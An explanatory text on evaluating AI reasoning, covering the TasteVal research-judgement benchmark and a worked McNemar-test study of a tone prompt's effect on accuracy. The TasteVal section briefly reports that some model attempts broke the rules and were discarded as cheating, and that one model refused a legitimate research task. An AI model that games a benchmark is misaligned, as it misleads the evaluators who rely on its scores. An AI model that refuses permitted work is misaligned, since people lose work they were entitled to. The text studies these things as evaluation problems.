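| One model does better than another on such tasks | The same questions and budget, and a format that suits both |
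| The model's right answers usually rest on sound reasoning | A low g, or people who read the solutions |
| The model will succeed on a different kind of task | Evidence that both kinds draw on the same ability, such as results from controlled changes |
| The model uses a particular mechanism | Rival mechanisms that predict different results, or access to the internals |

Even the first claim goes beyond the questions in the test. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that estimate what it calls generalized accuracy and the uncertainty in it, including uncertainty from differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tried them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and they often gave more precise estimates than current methods. But no statistical model can make textbook problems representative of the problems a company's customers send in.

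Comparing two models is in one way easier than assessing one, because some errors affect both equally. An answer key with five mistakes will lower both scores by about the same amount. But a difference in g doesn't cancel out. Suppose two models both score 60% on four-option questions, but when stuck, one guesses at random and the other rules out options first. By the earlier calculation, the first reasoned soundly on half of the questions and the second on 36%. The two models are equally good at multiple-choice tests, even though the first reasons soundly more often.

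The last claim is at the bottom because a low g rules out only guessing and other methods that usually fail. It doesn't distinguish between two methods that both work, such as factoring and Euclid's method.

### TasteVal: testing judgement with execution held fixed

An evaluator can learn more about one part of thinking by holding the others fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for judgement in AI research, meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In an ordinary test, a model with mediocre ideas could score well because it writes excellent code. In *TasteVal*, the model under test is the Researcher and can only describe experiments. A second model, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a model or a person. A monitor first checks that each description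 leaves no research decisions to the Coder.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight real tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar one. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. Its score depends on how well that model predicts new text in all nine languages. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, or 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees its results on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set.

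For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder, at least two on each task. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement by how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the results varied greatly between them.

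This design meets most of the conditions above. The tasks are new, the budget is fixed, and no lucky guess can produce a well-trained model. A deliberately poor solution sets the zero point. Nearly all the reasoning models used their highest effort setting. Jaffe and Sherburn searched every attempt for cheating and discarded results that broke the rules. Opus 5.5 refused one task, which they treated as missing data, not a failure. Comparing Opus 5.5 with the experts on the other seven tasks gave almost the same result, 2.25.

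Splitting the work might have made the test unfair to models that think better when they can see their own code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, but the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The Coder might also understand another Claude model better than it understands a person or a rival company's model. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that the multipliers could change with a different Coder.

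The result supports comparing Opus 5.5 with experts on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show that the model reasons as they do. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, whose estimated multiplier was also above 1, rarely repeated an experiment. A model can come close to the experts overall, or even beat them, while being worse at one part of the job.

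The tasks are also tidier than most research because the Researcher can always see a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had the score when they worked, so 0.54 probably understates the model's performance relative to theirs.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. TasteVal is therefore not a test of research judgement in general.

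Other tests of research judgement use different standards. Anthropic's TASTE asks models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research and scores them by agreement with experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. Comparing proposals is much cheaper than running the experiments, but a model would lose marks for choosing a good idea that experts undervalue. In *rTaste* (2026), a model proposes and ranks five inexpensive experiments, and a separate system attempts all five. An evaluator can then find out whether the model was wrong to rank an experiment last. TasteVal can't show this because nobody runs the experiments that a Researcher rejects.

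### A worked study: does a prompt make a model think worse?

Suppose a company adds a prompt to a closed model, telling it to sound warm and confident, and wants to know whether this worsens its thinking. Its evaluators write 200 new word problems whose answers are hard to guess. They give each problem to the model once with the prompt and once without, in separate conversations and in random order. The model version, effort setting and token limit stay the same. In this invented example, the model gets 124 right without the prompt (62%) and 110 right with it (55%):

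| | Right with the prompt | Wrong with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the prompt** | 100 | 24 |
| **Wrong without the prompt** | 10 | 66 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 34 problems on which the two results differ. If the prompt made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either condition, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(24 − 10)² ÷ (24 + 10) = 5.76

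A value at least this large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives p ≈ 0.024, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the approximation. Treating 62% and 55% as results from two separate sets of problems would ignore the pairing and give p ≈ 0.16. The fall of 7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13 points, so the prompt probably does some harm, but the evaluators can't say how much.

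The prompt could have lowered the score without making the model reason less soundly:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| *Effort*: the model reasons for less time | Compare the counts of reasoning tokens, and repeat the test at a higher effort setting |
| *Length*: any added text would have had this effect, or chattier replies hit the token limit | Add a neutral prompt of the same length as a third condition, raise the limit, and count unfinished replies |
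| *Format*: the answer is right, but the marking program can't find it | Have people mark all the replies without knowing which condition they came from |
| *Refusals*: the model declines more often | Count refusals separately, and repeat the test on problems that it answered both times |

Effort differs from the other explanations because a model that stops thinking too soon is arguably thinking worse. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether to count stopping too soon as worse thinking. If they don't, they need to compare equal amounts of reasoning. With an open-weight model, they could stop both versions at the same length, as Carlon and colleagues did. With a closed model, they can only set limits and read token counts. They should not keep only the problems on which the reasoning happened to be equally long, since those may be unusually easy or hard.

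A few refusals or marking errors could change the result. Suppose the evaluators read the 24 replies that seemed to go wrong only with the prompt, and find that 4 contain the right answer in an unexpected form and 6 are refusals. They find no such cases among the 10 problems that seemed to go wrong only without the prompt. This leaves 14 problems against 10, so the statistic falls to 0.67 and p rises to 0.41. The prompt would still make the model less useful, since a customer gets nothing from a refusal, but there would be no good evidence that it damages the answers the model does give.

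Even if all 24 remain after these checks, the score alone can't show that the model's reasoning became less sound. With a = 95% and g = 2%, the earlier formula implies that the share of sound attempts fell from 65% to 57%. But the share could have stayed at 65% while a fell from 95% to 84%, because the model more often worked out the right answer and then copied it down wrongly. To find out which happened, someone has to read the written solutions, again without knowing which ones came from the prompt.

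The evaluators have also tested only one wording, so they can't yet say that a confident tone does harm in general. They would need to test several prompts that ask for confidence in different words. A repeat should also be larger. If the true effect is the size they observed, they would need about 270 problems to detect it four times out of five.

If the controls rule out the rival explanations, the evaluators could write: "On new word problems of this kind, this version of the model gave fewer right answers with our prompt than without it (55% versus 62%, p ≈ 0.016), and differences in reasoning length, prompt length, answer format and refusals did not explain the drop." They could replace "gave fewer right answers" with "reasoned soundly less often" only if the people who read the solutions found more invalid arguments with the prompt than without it.
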